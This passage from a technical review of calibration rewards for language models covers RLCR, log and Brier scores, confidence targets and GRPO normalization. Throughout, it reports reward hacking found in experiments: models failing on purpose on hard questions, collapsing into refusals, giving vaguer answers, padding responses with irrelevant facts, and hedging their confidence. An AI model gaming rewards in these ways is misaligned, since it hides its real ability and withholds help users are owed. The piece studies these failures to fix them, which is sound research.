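The fourth and fifth columns show the two hackable rewards. On the modified HotpotQA, they eliminated the largest share of right answers on the hardest questions, as the theory predicts. The doubled Brier term eliminated 16% of the right answers to easy questions and 54% of those to hard ones. The log score eliminated 68% and 90%, respectively. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

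A model can give up on hard questions while training improves its answers to easy ones, so its overall accuracy may still rise. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could therefore miss the problem entirely.

The thresholds from the formula don't fully explain the table. Under the doubled Brier term, failing on purpose should earn more reward than trying on any question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. Its average chance on the hard BigMath problems is well below that, but it kept trying, and its accuracy fell only from 32.3% to 31.9%. On DeepMath, where its average chance was higher, it deliberately failed almost every question.

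One possible reason is that the model's chance of success can vary widely between problems even when its average accuracy is 32%. If it solves a third of the problems and can tell which ones, its chance is near 100% on those and near 0% on the others, so it loses almost no reward by making honest attempts. Another possible reason is that the model may first learn to give up as a general habit. That habit would lower its reward on BigMath, where it answers most of the easier problems correctly, and raise it on DeepMath, where it fails on more than half of the problems overall. Tan and colleagues didn't test either explanation and leave the question of when hacking appears to future work.

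The two papers also report different results for the log score. Damani and colleagues' larger model kept nearly all of its accuracy on questions with complete information, after training on a mixture that included questions with missing paragraphs. Tan and colleagues' smaller model lost two thirds of its right answers even on the easy questions in their version. Both the models and the training details differed, so we can't attribute the difference in results to size alone.

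### Clipping the confidence

The log score is hackable because its penalty for a right answer has no limit as confidence approaches 0. Developers can impose a limit by clipping the confidence, so that the model can't go below some minimum m or above 1 − m. If the log score has weight k and a right answer earns an extra 1, failing never pays as long as

k ln((1 − m)/m) ≤ 1.

Tan and colleagues had their models state a whole number from 0 to 100, which they converted to a probability between about 0.5% and 99.5%. This range alone was too wide to satisfy the inequality, whose left side is 5.3 at full weight, and the models that collapsed under the log score in the table used this range. To satisfy the inequality by clipping alone, a developer would have to restrict confidence to between 27% and 73%, which would make the stated confidence much less informative.

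They therefore also reduced the weight of the log score to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. A right answer at the lowest confidence then earns 0, and a wrong one earns slightly less than 0. Accuracy was close to that of correctness-only training on every set of questions, as the last column of the table shows. If they had reduced the weight without clipping, failing on purpose would still have had a higher expected reward than trying on questions where the model had less than about a 1.3% chance of answering correctly.

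### When giving up is what we want

Developers sometimes prefer no answer to a bad guess. A medical assistant that is 10% sure of a diagnosis might do better to say it doesn't know. In that case, the incentive to give up is useful, as long as it applies only below a suitable confidence threshold.

Tan and colleagues suggest a way to set such a threshold t. They start with a non-hackable reward and subtract the constant f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. They prove that the best expected reward then falls as p increases to t and rises as p increases further.

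But applying this method to RLCR puts the break-even point at 2t, not t. The best expected reward becomes (p − t)². A model that gives up has p = 0 and earns t², so an honest attempt earns more only if p is greater than 2t. With t set to 30%, the model would earn more by giving up on every question where its chance of answering correctly is below 60%. A developer who wants a break-even point of 30% should set t to 15%, or use the simpler formula from earlier and give the Brier term a weight of 1/(1 − 0.3), about 1.43.

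### What the proofs assume

Both sets of proofs concern a model that gives one answer, which a grader marks entirely right or entirely wrong. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work and don't settle how a grader should treat a question that can't be answered from the information given. The grader could accept "not enough information" as a right answer that deserves 100% confidence, or expect a speculative answer with a confidence near 0.

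The proofs also require the grader's standards to stay fixed, and they guarantee useful confidence only if its judgments are accurate. In the formulas, p is the probability that the grader will accept the answer. If the grader rejects some right answers because of their wording, a model that is right 90% of the time but accepted 70% of the time scores best by stating 70% confidence. If the grader accepts vague answers, the "best effort" that the reward favors may be a vague answer. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers, partly because errors by the automatic grader could make training unstable.

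Finally, the proofs compare strategies by expected reward, so they show that an honest attempt is the best strategy but not that training will find it.

### When training misses the best strategy

RLCR has failed in at least one setting where its guarantee should apply. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia over several steps. They tested three models on three sets of questions, and in eight of the nine combinations, RLCR's reward led to lower accuracy than a reward for correctness alone. The researchers call this reward hacking and trace it to an overlap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Under RLCR, right and wrong answers both earn 0 when given with 0% confidence.

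They tried two ways of separating the rewards. One was to reduce the weight of the Brier term to a third, so that a right answer always earns at least 2/3. The other was a new margin-separated reward, which gives

- 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer, and
- −β₂q² for a wrong answer,

where β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. A right answer then earns at least 1, and a wrong answer earns at most 0.

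The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The last column is each model's accuracy minus its Brier score, which is the average reward the model would have received under RLCR.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 22.3% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
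| Correctness + one third of Brier | 44.5% | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Training on RLCR's reward halved the accuracy, but this doesn't contradict the theorem. The model trained on the margin-separated reward would have earned more under RLCR than the model trained on RLCR. A model that gave the margin-separated model's answers and always stated 45.5% confidence would have earned 0.21. Training on RLCR therefore failed to find a strategy that would have earned much more reward.

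Overconfidence at the start of training may explain why. Under RLCR, a model with chance p of being right that states confidence q earns 2pq − q² on average. If it has a 40% chance and states 95%, it earns −0.14. It could raise its reward to 0.16 by stating its true chance, or to 0 by giving up and stating 0% confidence. Training can reinforce either change. If the model starts giving up before it learns honest confidence, it produces fewer right answers for training to reinforce, and it may get stuck giving up. Xuan and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

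Tan and colleagues report a similar case, in which one of their strictly non-hackable rewards gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, penalizing overconfidence very heavily. On DeepMath, it reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 53.1% to 33.1% on easy problems and from 41.9% to 29.2% on hard ones. A model that reports its confidence honestly has no reason to answer wrongly under this reward, but one that is still overconfident loses a lot by trying to answer correctly.

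A margin between the rewards for right and wrong answers reduces this risk. With β₁ = β₂ = 1, the model that has a 40% chance of being right but states 95% confidence earns 0.26 on average by trying, so it no longer gains by giving up. The margin also strengthens the incentive to try hard questions. At a 10% chance of success, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.01 under RLCR and 0.11 under this version of the margin-separated reward.

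### Is the margin-separated reward still proper?

The margin-separated reward is a proper scoring rule only if its two constants are equal. For a model with chance p of being right, the expected reward changes with the stated confidence at the rate

2β₁p(1 − q) − 2β₂(1 − p)q.

Setting this to zero gives the best report:

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)).

The stated confidence that earns the most reward equals p, the model's chance of being right, for every p only when β₁ = β₂. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right earns the most by stating 67%, and if β₂ is twice β₁, by stating 33%. Xuan and colleagues' definition requires only that both constants be positive, so it doesn't guarantee that stating honest confidence earns the most.

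When the constants share a value β, the reward is a Brier term of weight β combined with a reward of 1 + β for correctness. The best expected reward is then p + βp², which satisfies all of Tan and colleagues' conditions.

Even with unequal constants, a model never gains by failing on purpose, because a right answer scores at least 1 more than a wrong one at any stated confidence. The confidence that maximizes expected reward also still rises with p, the true chance of being right, so a model that had learned to report it would rank its answers correctly. A developer who knew the constants could calculate p from the stated confidence, but a user who took the number at face value would be misled.

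## Choosing easier targets and vaguer answers

The rewards that make an honest attempt the best strategy assume that someone other than the model has decided what counts as an answer. Tan and colleagues explicitly assume that every question has a fixed, well-defined set of correct answers. If a model can influence what the grader judges, it can raise its chance of being right without failing on purpose or learning anything. It makes a sincere claim and states its confidence accurately, but the claim is easier to get right or less informative than the one the user wanted.

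A model can do this in four ways. Suppose a user is interested in railway engineers. If the model can choose the question, it can write about a famous engineer instead of an obscure one. If the user asks when a particular engineer was born, it can answer "in the nineteenth century" instead of giving the year. If the user asks for a biography, it can leave out every claim it is unsure of. It can also abstain, which means declining to answer.

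None of these choices is bad in itself, and many users would prefer "in the 1840s" to an invented date. But the reward can be higher for the vaguer answer even when the user would prefer the model's best guess.

### Why best effort can mean a vague answer

Under RLCR, an honest answer with chance p of being right earns p² on average. Suppose the grader accepts any true answer to the question about the engineer's birth.

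| Answer | Chance of being right | Average reward, correctness only | Average reward, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Year | 65% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Decade | 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Century | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

With a plain correctness reward, the expected reward for giving the century is already 1.9 times that for giving the exact date. With RLCR it is 3.6 times as high, so the calibration term strengthens the incentive to be vague. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because being vague is one way to raise the chance of being right.

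Calibration measures don't detect the problem either. A model that answers "in the nineteenth century" with 95% confidence, and is right 95% of the time, is perfectly calibrated. Its expected Brier score is about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for the exact date.

The same arithmetic applies to choosing questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on 40% of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. Its average RLCR reward is 0.35 if a developer assigns the questions at random, but 0.81 if the model can pick only the ones it is likely to get right.

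### Putting a price on wrong answers

Developers can control abstention more directly than the other three choices, because they can set its reward relative to that of a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose that evaluations also state this price in the prompt. They use the quiz scores described earlier: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The threshold t is called an explicit confidence target when the prompt states it. A model with chance p of being right earns on average

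p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer costs 1 point when t is 0.5 and 9 points when t is 0.9. When t is 0, the score is ordinary accuracy, and guessing never costs anything.

The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a meaning for an acronym does less harm than inventing a capacity limit for an elevator. Suppose a wrong capacity limit does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. Then t should be 0.9. If a developer sets t to 0.5 instead, the model will answer when it is 60% sure, and each of those answers will have an expected value to the user of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3.

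A threshold can also be too high. If a wrong acronym does only a quarter as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold t should be 0.2. If t is 0.9, the model abstains even when it is 80% sure, although its answers would be worth 0.75 on average, counting a right answer as 1.

The main reason to state the threshold is that no single hidden threshold suits both cases. In Kalai and colleagues' example, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on plain accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. But o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. When the questions stated how the grader would score errors and abstentions, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model, because it could guess when the stated scoring didn't penalize errors.

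A confidence target doesn't stop a model from being vague. The score doesn't measure usefulness, even though *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of this work, describes the goal as giving the most useful response in which the model is at least t confident. With t at 0.75, the decade is the most specific answer in the table that meets the threshold, but it scores 0.2 on average, while the century scores 0.8.

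### Training models to follow the target

Some models respond to a stated threshold without special training. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Google's Gemma 27B tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39% if it was given no threshold. When the prompt set a threshold, the model abstained more often as that threshold rose.

Teaching this with reinforcement learning proved harder. In an earlier attempt, Wu and colleagues varied the threshold during training, but the model made about the same number of errors whatever threshold the prompt set. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure largely to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO compares several responses to the same prompt by subtracting their average reward from each response's reward and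 dividing by the standard deviation.

Suppose half of the responses in a group are wrong and the other half abstain. With t at 0.5, they receive rewards of −1 and 0, which GRPO converts to −1 and +1. With t at 0.9, they receive −9 and 0, which GRPO also converts to −1 and +1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The threshold changes the converted rewards only if a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

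The researchers' method, RLEC, leaves out the division. To keep the largest penalties from dominating training, it also multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)^b, with b rising from 0 to 1 as training proceeds. This factor is always positive, so answering still raises the expected reward only when p is greater than t.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and tested it on eight benchmarks. Raising the target accuracy from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the average abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. The model adjusted to the target, but still fell short of 90% accuracy when the target was 0.9. Multiplying these averages suggests that wrong answers fell from roughly 26% to 10% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from roughly 55% to 41%.

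Accuracy among answered questions is easy to misread for this reason. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) independently tested five methods for making models more factual. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the untrained model answered 188 and got 34 right (18.1%). After training with a method called FLAME, the model looked more accurate because it attempted fewer questions. It answered 149 and got 32 right (21.5%).

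Another of the five methods gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering has an expected score of 3p − 1, which is higher than the score for abstaining only when p is above two thirds. The prompt never states this threshold. Small models' chance of answering correctly is far below it on most SimpleQA questions, and the developers' released version abstained on most of them. When Amatya and colleagues trained their own models with the published learning rate, or without the initial supervised stage, the models collapsed into refusing.

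### Fewer claims and emptier claims

Automatic checkers split a long answer into separate claims and look for evidence for each, because a grader usually can't compare the whole text with one reference answer. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

A model can raise its precision by leaving things out. Suppose it can make ten claims about a person that each have a 99% chance of being true, and another 40 that each have a 70% chance. If it writes all 50, about 38 will be true, and its precision will be about 76%. If it writes only the ten safest, its precision will be about 99%, but the reader will get about 28 fewer true claims.

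In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write ten responses to each prompt, then used supervised fine-tuning to train it on the one with the highest precision. Average precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9% across six benchmarks, but the number of supported claims per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of up to three terms. The precision term is F/(T + 1) and the detail term is ln(1 + F), where T is the number of claims and F is the number that the checker finds support for. The relevance term is 1 if an AI judge prefers the response to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table below shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's response to the original's.

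| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision + detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision + relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

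The precision reward did not make the model write fewer true claims here. One likely reason is the 1 that Chen and colleagues added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If every claim is true, a response with one claim earns 0.50, one with ten earns 0.91, and one with fifty earns 0.98. The formula therefore rewards some detail even without the separate term.

Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the responses did even worse with the judge because the model had padded them with true but irrelevant general statements. In an early experiment, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes is. The model answered that he is an immigration attorney and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

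The relevance term largely fixed this and lowered precision by less than two points, but a larger weight on detail brought the padding back. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem with answers that had become too brief or uninformative. The researchers tried rewarding the model for winning a comparison on informativeness, but this barely increased the number of claims. They also tried rewarding it for making as many claims as it had before training, and found that more claims meant lower accuracy.

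Chen and colleagues' results come mostly from automatic judges, so the independent test by Amatya and colleagues is useful. The table shows their results on 490 biographies. The last row is for FAITH, which rewards a model for matching short reference answers.

| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Supported and relevant claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 35.1% |
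| Chen and colleagues' method | 25.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 37.4% |

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce Chen and colleagues' method with only a tenth of the original training, so their results can't show that the full version fails. They found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies, and responses with more of these claims earned higher rewards. They call this reward hacking. But training probably didn't cause the padding in this run, because they report 1.4 such claims per biography from the untrained model and 1.1 from the trained one.

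FAITH had the highest precision because it wrote almost nothing. Its ranking depends on how the grader treats responses without claims. On a set of general instructions, its precision was 10.1% when such responses counted as zero, but 78.1% when the researchers left them out. The untrained model scored 61.8%.

### Workers who set their own targets

Economists have studied a similar problem in factories. A manager whose bonus depends on meeting a target has a reason to persuade the planners that little is possible. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Weitzman, 1976) analyzes a 1971 reform meant to remove this incentive by letting each enterprise choose its own target.

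The planners first assign a target A and a bonus B. The enterprise can then choose a different target T, which changes the planned bonus to B + β(T − A). If it goes on to produce y units, its final bonus is

- the planned bonus plus α(y − T) if it reaches the target, or
- the planned bonus minus γ(T − y) if it falls short.

The coefficients must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ. Suppose the planners assign a target of 100 units and a bonus of 1,000, with α = 6, β = 10 and γ = 14.

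| Chosen target | Bonus for 100 units | Bonus for 120 units | Bonus for 140 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,120 | 1,240 |
| 120 | 920 | 1,200 | 1,320 |
| 140 | 840 | 1,120 | 1,400 |

In each column, the bonus is highest when the target equals the output, so an enterprise that knows how much it can produce does best by announcing that amount as its target. The bonus also rises with output along each row, so an enterprise never gains by producing less, whatever its target. Like RLCR for a single answer, the scheme rewards an honest forecast without rewarding deliberate failure.

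If output is uncertain, raising the target by one unit gains the enterprise β − α when it reaches the target and loses it γ − β when it doesn't. The best target is therefore one it can reach with probability (γ − β)/(γ − α). In the example, this probability is 4/8, so the enterprise announces its median output. If γ were 22, it would choose a lower target that it could reach 75% of the time.

The announced target is partly self-fulfilling because workers can adjust their effort. Suppose each extra unit takes effort that they value at 12. Making up a shortfall is worthwhile because each unit avoids a penalty of 14, but exceeding the target isn't, because each unit earns only 6. The enterprise therefore works up to its target and stops. Weitzman considers this an advantage because planners can rely on the announced figure.

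Under the scheme, an enterprise may hold back output this year to avoid a harder target later, because planners tend to base future targets on past output. The reform reduced this problem by setting the figures for five years at a time. Enterprises that dislike risk also choose lower targets than the formula implies.

The most important assumption here, stated in a footnote, is that the enterprise can't change its mix of products. If planners count pairs of shoes, a factory that is free to make only the simplest shoe will announce a high target, reach it and collect a large bonus. Its forecast is honest and its output is high, but the shops don't get the shoes they need. A model does much the same thing when it fills a biography with easy facts.

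### Fixing what the grader judges

Developers can stop a model from choosing easy questions by assigning the questions it gets. The model can still select among them by abstaining, so developers should also report how many it answered. Assigning questions doesn't prevent vague answers unless the grader also requires a certain level of detail.

For some questions, a developer can fix the possible answers too. Suppose the model must give a probability for each year from 1801 to 1900 and one for all other years. A model that can identify only the century has to spread its 95% over a hundred years. If the model in the first table did this, its expected log score would be −4.57. It could reach −2.17 by putting 65% on the year it rates most likely and spreading another 30% over the rest of the century. The log score is safe here because the model can't influence when the engineer was born. But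 fixing the answers only works when someone can list them in advance.

Another remedy is to give extra credit for specific answers. RLCR would favor the exact date in the first table only if the date were worth at least 3.6 times as much as the century. If the developer makes it worth ten times as much, the model will give a date whenever it is more than about 30% sure. Credit for specificity therefore works like a confidence target, and setting it badly again produces either guesses or empty answers. Counting claims, as the detail term does, is a crude way to reward specificity, because a trivial claim counts as much as an informative one.

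A developer can instead let the user decide how much detail to give up. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making uncertain parts of a response less specific, with a threshold that trades detail for reliability. In *Factuality on Demand* (2026), the prompt states what share of the facts must be correct. The training examples meet each requirement by removing as little as possible, starting with the least certain content, so the model doesn't learn to drop facts it is sure of. But when the requirement was 100%, only 23.6% of the responses contained only verified facts.

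Scoring long answers against a fixed list of required facts deals most directly with omission and padding. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores a response on both the truth of its claims and its coverage of a checklist. If the list contains 50 facts, a response with only the ten safest covers at most 20% of it, and adding facts about immigration law to a biography doesn't increase its coverage.

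A required number of claims is a poor substitute for such a list, because any true claim counts toward it. The number is also arbitrary, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing it could shift a model's combined score for precision and coverage by more than 0.1 without any change to the responses.

Nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in a good answer, so *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* builds its list from verified facts that the original model already stated. A model trained this way gets no coverage credit for relevant facts missing from that list.

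An AI judge can assess relevance without a list, but it can reject useful details. In Amatya and colleagues' study, two of the researchers checked a sample of claims by hand and found that the judge was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. A model trained against such a judge could learn to leave out relevant facts.

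## Hedged and inflated self-ratings

A model can also leave its answers unchanged and adjust only the confidence it states. It can hedge by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, or it can inflate the number. Which earns more reward depends on how the developer scores stated confidence.

### What a constant report gives up

A model that always states its overall accuracy, also called its base rate, as its confidence is perfectly calibrated. For example, a model that gets six out of ten questions right would state 60% on every question.

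The Brier score, where lower is better, does penalize the lack of discrimination. To see how, we group together the answers with the same stated confidence. Let q be the confidence stated in a group, r the share of that group's answers that are right, and a the accuracy over all questions. Then

Brier score = average of (q − r)² − average of (r − a)² + a(1 − a),

where each average is over all the answers. The first term is the loss from poor calibration. The second is the gain from discrimination. The last depends only on accuracy, and is 0.24 here.

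| Stated confidence | Calibration loss | Discrimination gain | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on every question | 0.16 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% on five questions (four right), 40% on the others (two right) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100% on the first five, 60% on the others | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 100% on the six right answers, 0% on the four wrong ones | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

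The second and fourth rows have the same Brier score, but the fourth is more useful to someone with time to check only five answers. Checking the five with lower confidence would catch three of the four errors. With a constant report, the user would have to pick five at random and would catch two errors on average.

The table also suggests why training might produce a hedger. A model that starts out always claiming certainty can improve its score by 0.16 just by learning its base rate. Learning to separate the questions into two groups improves it by only another 0.04.

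### Forecasters who gain by misreporting

A forecaster can become well calibrated without knowing the base rate in advance. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) recount a 1998 proof by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that this is possible for any sequence of yes-or-no events, even if an adversary who has seen all the earlier forecasts and outcomes picks each event. The guaranteed upper bound on the average calibration error shrinks with the cube root of the number of forecasts, so a thousand times as many forecasts makes the bound ten times smaller. The method corrects for past errors and requires no understanding of what causes the events.

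Haghtalab and colleagues ask whether a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would want to report them. They call a calibration measure truthful if honest forecasts get the best expected score, or close to it. They find that the usual measures, including expected calibration error, are far from truthful.

One of their examples works like a three-day weather cycle. The first day is wet or dry with equal probability, the second is always dry, and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster gives the chance of rain on these days as 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 cycles, the number of wet first days will typically differ from 50 by about four, so the honest forecaster gets a small calibration error by chance.

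A strategic forecaster can avoid this error by misreporting one of the certain days:

| Weather on the first day | Forecast for day 1 | Forecast for day 2 (always dry) | Forecast for day 3 (always wet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Dry | 50% | 0% | 50% |

If the first day is wet, the forecaster balances it by also forecasting 50% for the second day, which it knows will be dry. If the first day is dry, it instead forecasts 50% for the third day, which it knows will be wet. Every cycle then contains exactly two forecasts of 50%, one followed by rain and one not, so the calibration error is zero. But in every cycle the forecaster has hidden something it knew for certain, and its average Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

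The problem extends beyond contrived sequences. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that whenever events are independent and none is close to certain, some dishonest strategy scores much better than honesty on smooth calibration error, a common measure.

These strategies require the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, which a language model usually can't do during training. But even without this feedback, a model can get a lower calibration error by reporting the same probability every time than by reporting honestly. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and knows its exact chance of getting each one right. The chance is 5% on 100 of them, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. If the model reports these chances honestly, random variation within each group gives it an expected calibration error of about 0.03. If it reports 50% every time, the variation averages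 out over all 1,000 questions and the error is about 0.01. The Brier score correctly ranks honest reporting as better, with a score of 0.17 compared with 0.25 for the constant report (lower is better).

Haghtalab and colleagues propose computing the smooth calibration error on random subsets of the forecasts, and prove that honest forecasting then scores within a constant factor of the best possible. A strategic forecaster can't know which past errors will count, so it can't reliably cancel them. Proper scoring rules make honest forecasting optimal, but they penalize even a perfect forecaster when the events are random.

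Taking random subsets doesn't fix every measure. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) examines the U-calibration error, which a forecaster can game by stating 5/8 for half of a sequence and then continuing until the earlier errors cancel. Subsets largely remove the benefit of doing this, but the measure has two other weaknesses that subsets alone can't fix, one of which also involves hedging.

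Developers should train language models on a proper scoring rule and report discrimination alongside calibration error. If they choose a model on calibration error alone, they may pick the one that hedges most.

### What did RLCR teach the model?

Reporting the same confidence for every answer could have matched RLCR's low calibration error on HotpotQA. It would also have cut the Brier score from the correctness-only model's 0.37 to about 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. A constant report could therefore have achieved more than four fifths of RLCR's improvement in Brier score without any knowledge of individual answers.

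The rest required telling right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier, a second copy of the base model, to read the correctness-only model's answers and estimate whether each is right. The table compares AUROC, which measures this ability to discriminate and is always 0.50 for a constant report. The models in the last column were trained separately on mathematics.

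| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only model, stated when asked | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Correctness-only model, probability of the answer's text | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

RLCR clearly taught the model more than its base rate. But on HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's text probabilities ranked the answers slightly better, although they were far too high. That model already had the information needed to rank the answers, so RLCR may have mainly taught the model to state its confidence at the right level. A developer could try rescaling the text probabilities to match observed accuracy, which would preserve their ranking. This method takes less compute, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

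This explanation doesn't work for mathematics, where RLCR's confidence was informative even though the text probabilities were almost useless. But the separate classifier, which judged the answers from outside the model, did better than RLCR there, so these results don't show that RLCR gave the model special access to itself. The best evidence for RLCR comes from the six other datasets, where it ranked answers better than any alternative.

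Writing about its doubts seems to help the model rate its confidence accurately. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis of what might be wrong with its answer, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Its Brier score rose to 0.23, barely better than it would get by reporting the same confidence for every answer.

They also ran a test that a hedger would fail. They sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. A model that always says 60% would reach 120% if it gave two contradictory answers. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA and often higher on other datasets, but still lower than the correctness-only model's.

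### Rewards that lean one way

A reward can be highest in expectation for honest confidence and still penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. Tan and colleagues order several such rewards from those lenient toward overconfidence to those lenient toward underconfidence. The table applies their formulas to a model with a 70% chance of being right, and shows how much expected reward it loses by stating 90% or 50% instead of 70%. The table uses their names for the rewards, except for RLCR's, which they call Brier-1.

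| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a model's uncertainty about its chance of being right is not enough to make it lean toward the error with the smaller penalty, although Tan and colleagues suggest that it is. If the chance is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, the overall chance is 70%, and every such rule makes 70% the best report.

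The asymmetry does matter if the model can't control its stated number precisely. Suppose the number is equally likely to be 20 percentage points above or below some central value. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, the best central value is 70% under RLCR's reward, 60% under the Brier-log hybrid and about 75% under Overconfidence-1000.

Training may also stop before the model reaches the best report. Models tend to start out overconfident, and Overconfidence-1000 penalizes a 20-point overstatement only a tenth as much as RLCR's reward does, so the pressure to correct this overconfidence is weak.

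The experiments can't separate these explanations, but as Tan and colleagues predicted, models trained with rewards closer to the underconfident end of the spectrum tended to be less overconfident. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often gave badly formatted answers that counted as wrong. The less overconfident models were not necessarily underconfident. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B was well calibrated with both RLCR's reward and the Brier-log hybrid, even though the hybrid penalizes overconfidence much more.

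### How normalization creates overconfidence

The training algorithm can also cancel the effect of a proper scoring rule. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation, described earlier, makes models severely overconfident when they predict uncertain events.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model makes two predictions, 70% and 90%. Both receive a log score based on the same outcome.

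| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Score for 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| After division, 70% | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| After division, 90% | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Before the division, a prediction of 90% scores slightly better than 70% when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't, so 70% does better on average. The division makes these two differences the same size. Since the event usually happens, training then reinforces the exaggerated prediction. The Brier score would give the same result in this example, because with two predictions, the division preserves only which one scored higher.

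With larger groups, the distortion depends on the model's current predictions. Bereket and Leskovec show that it is small while the predictions are spread evenly. As the predictions concentrate above 50%, the scores vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence the most. This makes the model more overconfident, which strengthens the distortion.

They first tested this on simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of a "yes". GRPO pushed the predictions to the lowest allowed value, 1%, in categories where the true probability was below 50%, and to the highest, 99%, where it was higher. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether, in real biology experiments, reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity in the cell.

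| Training method | Calibration error, simulation | AUROC, simulation | Calibration error, biology | AUROC, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |

Two other algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, PPO and RLOO, also produced well-calibrated predictions. Accuracy was nearly the same in every case because it depends only on which side of 50% a prediction falls, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration.

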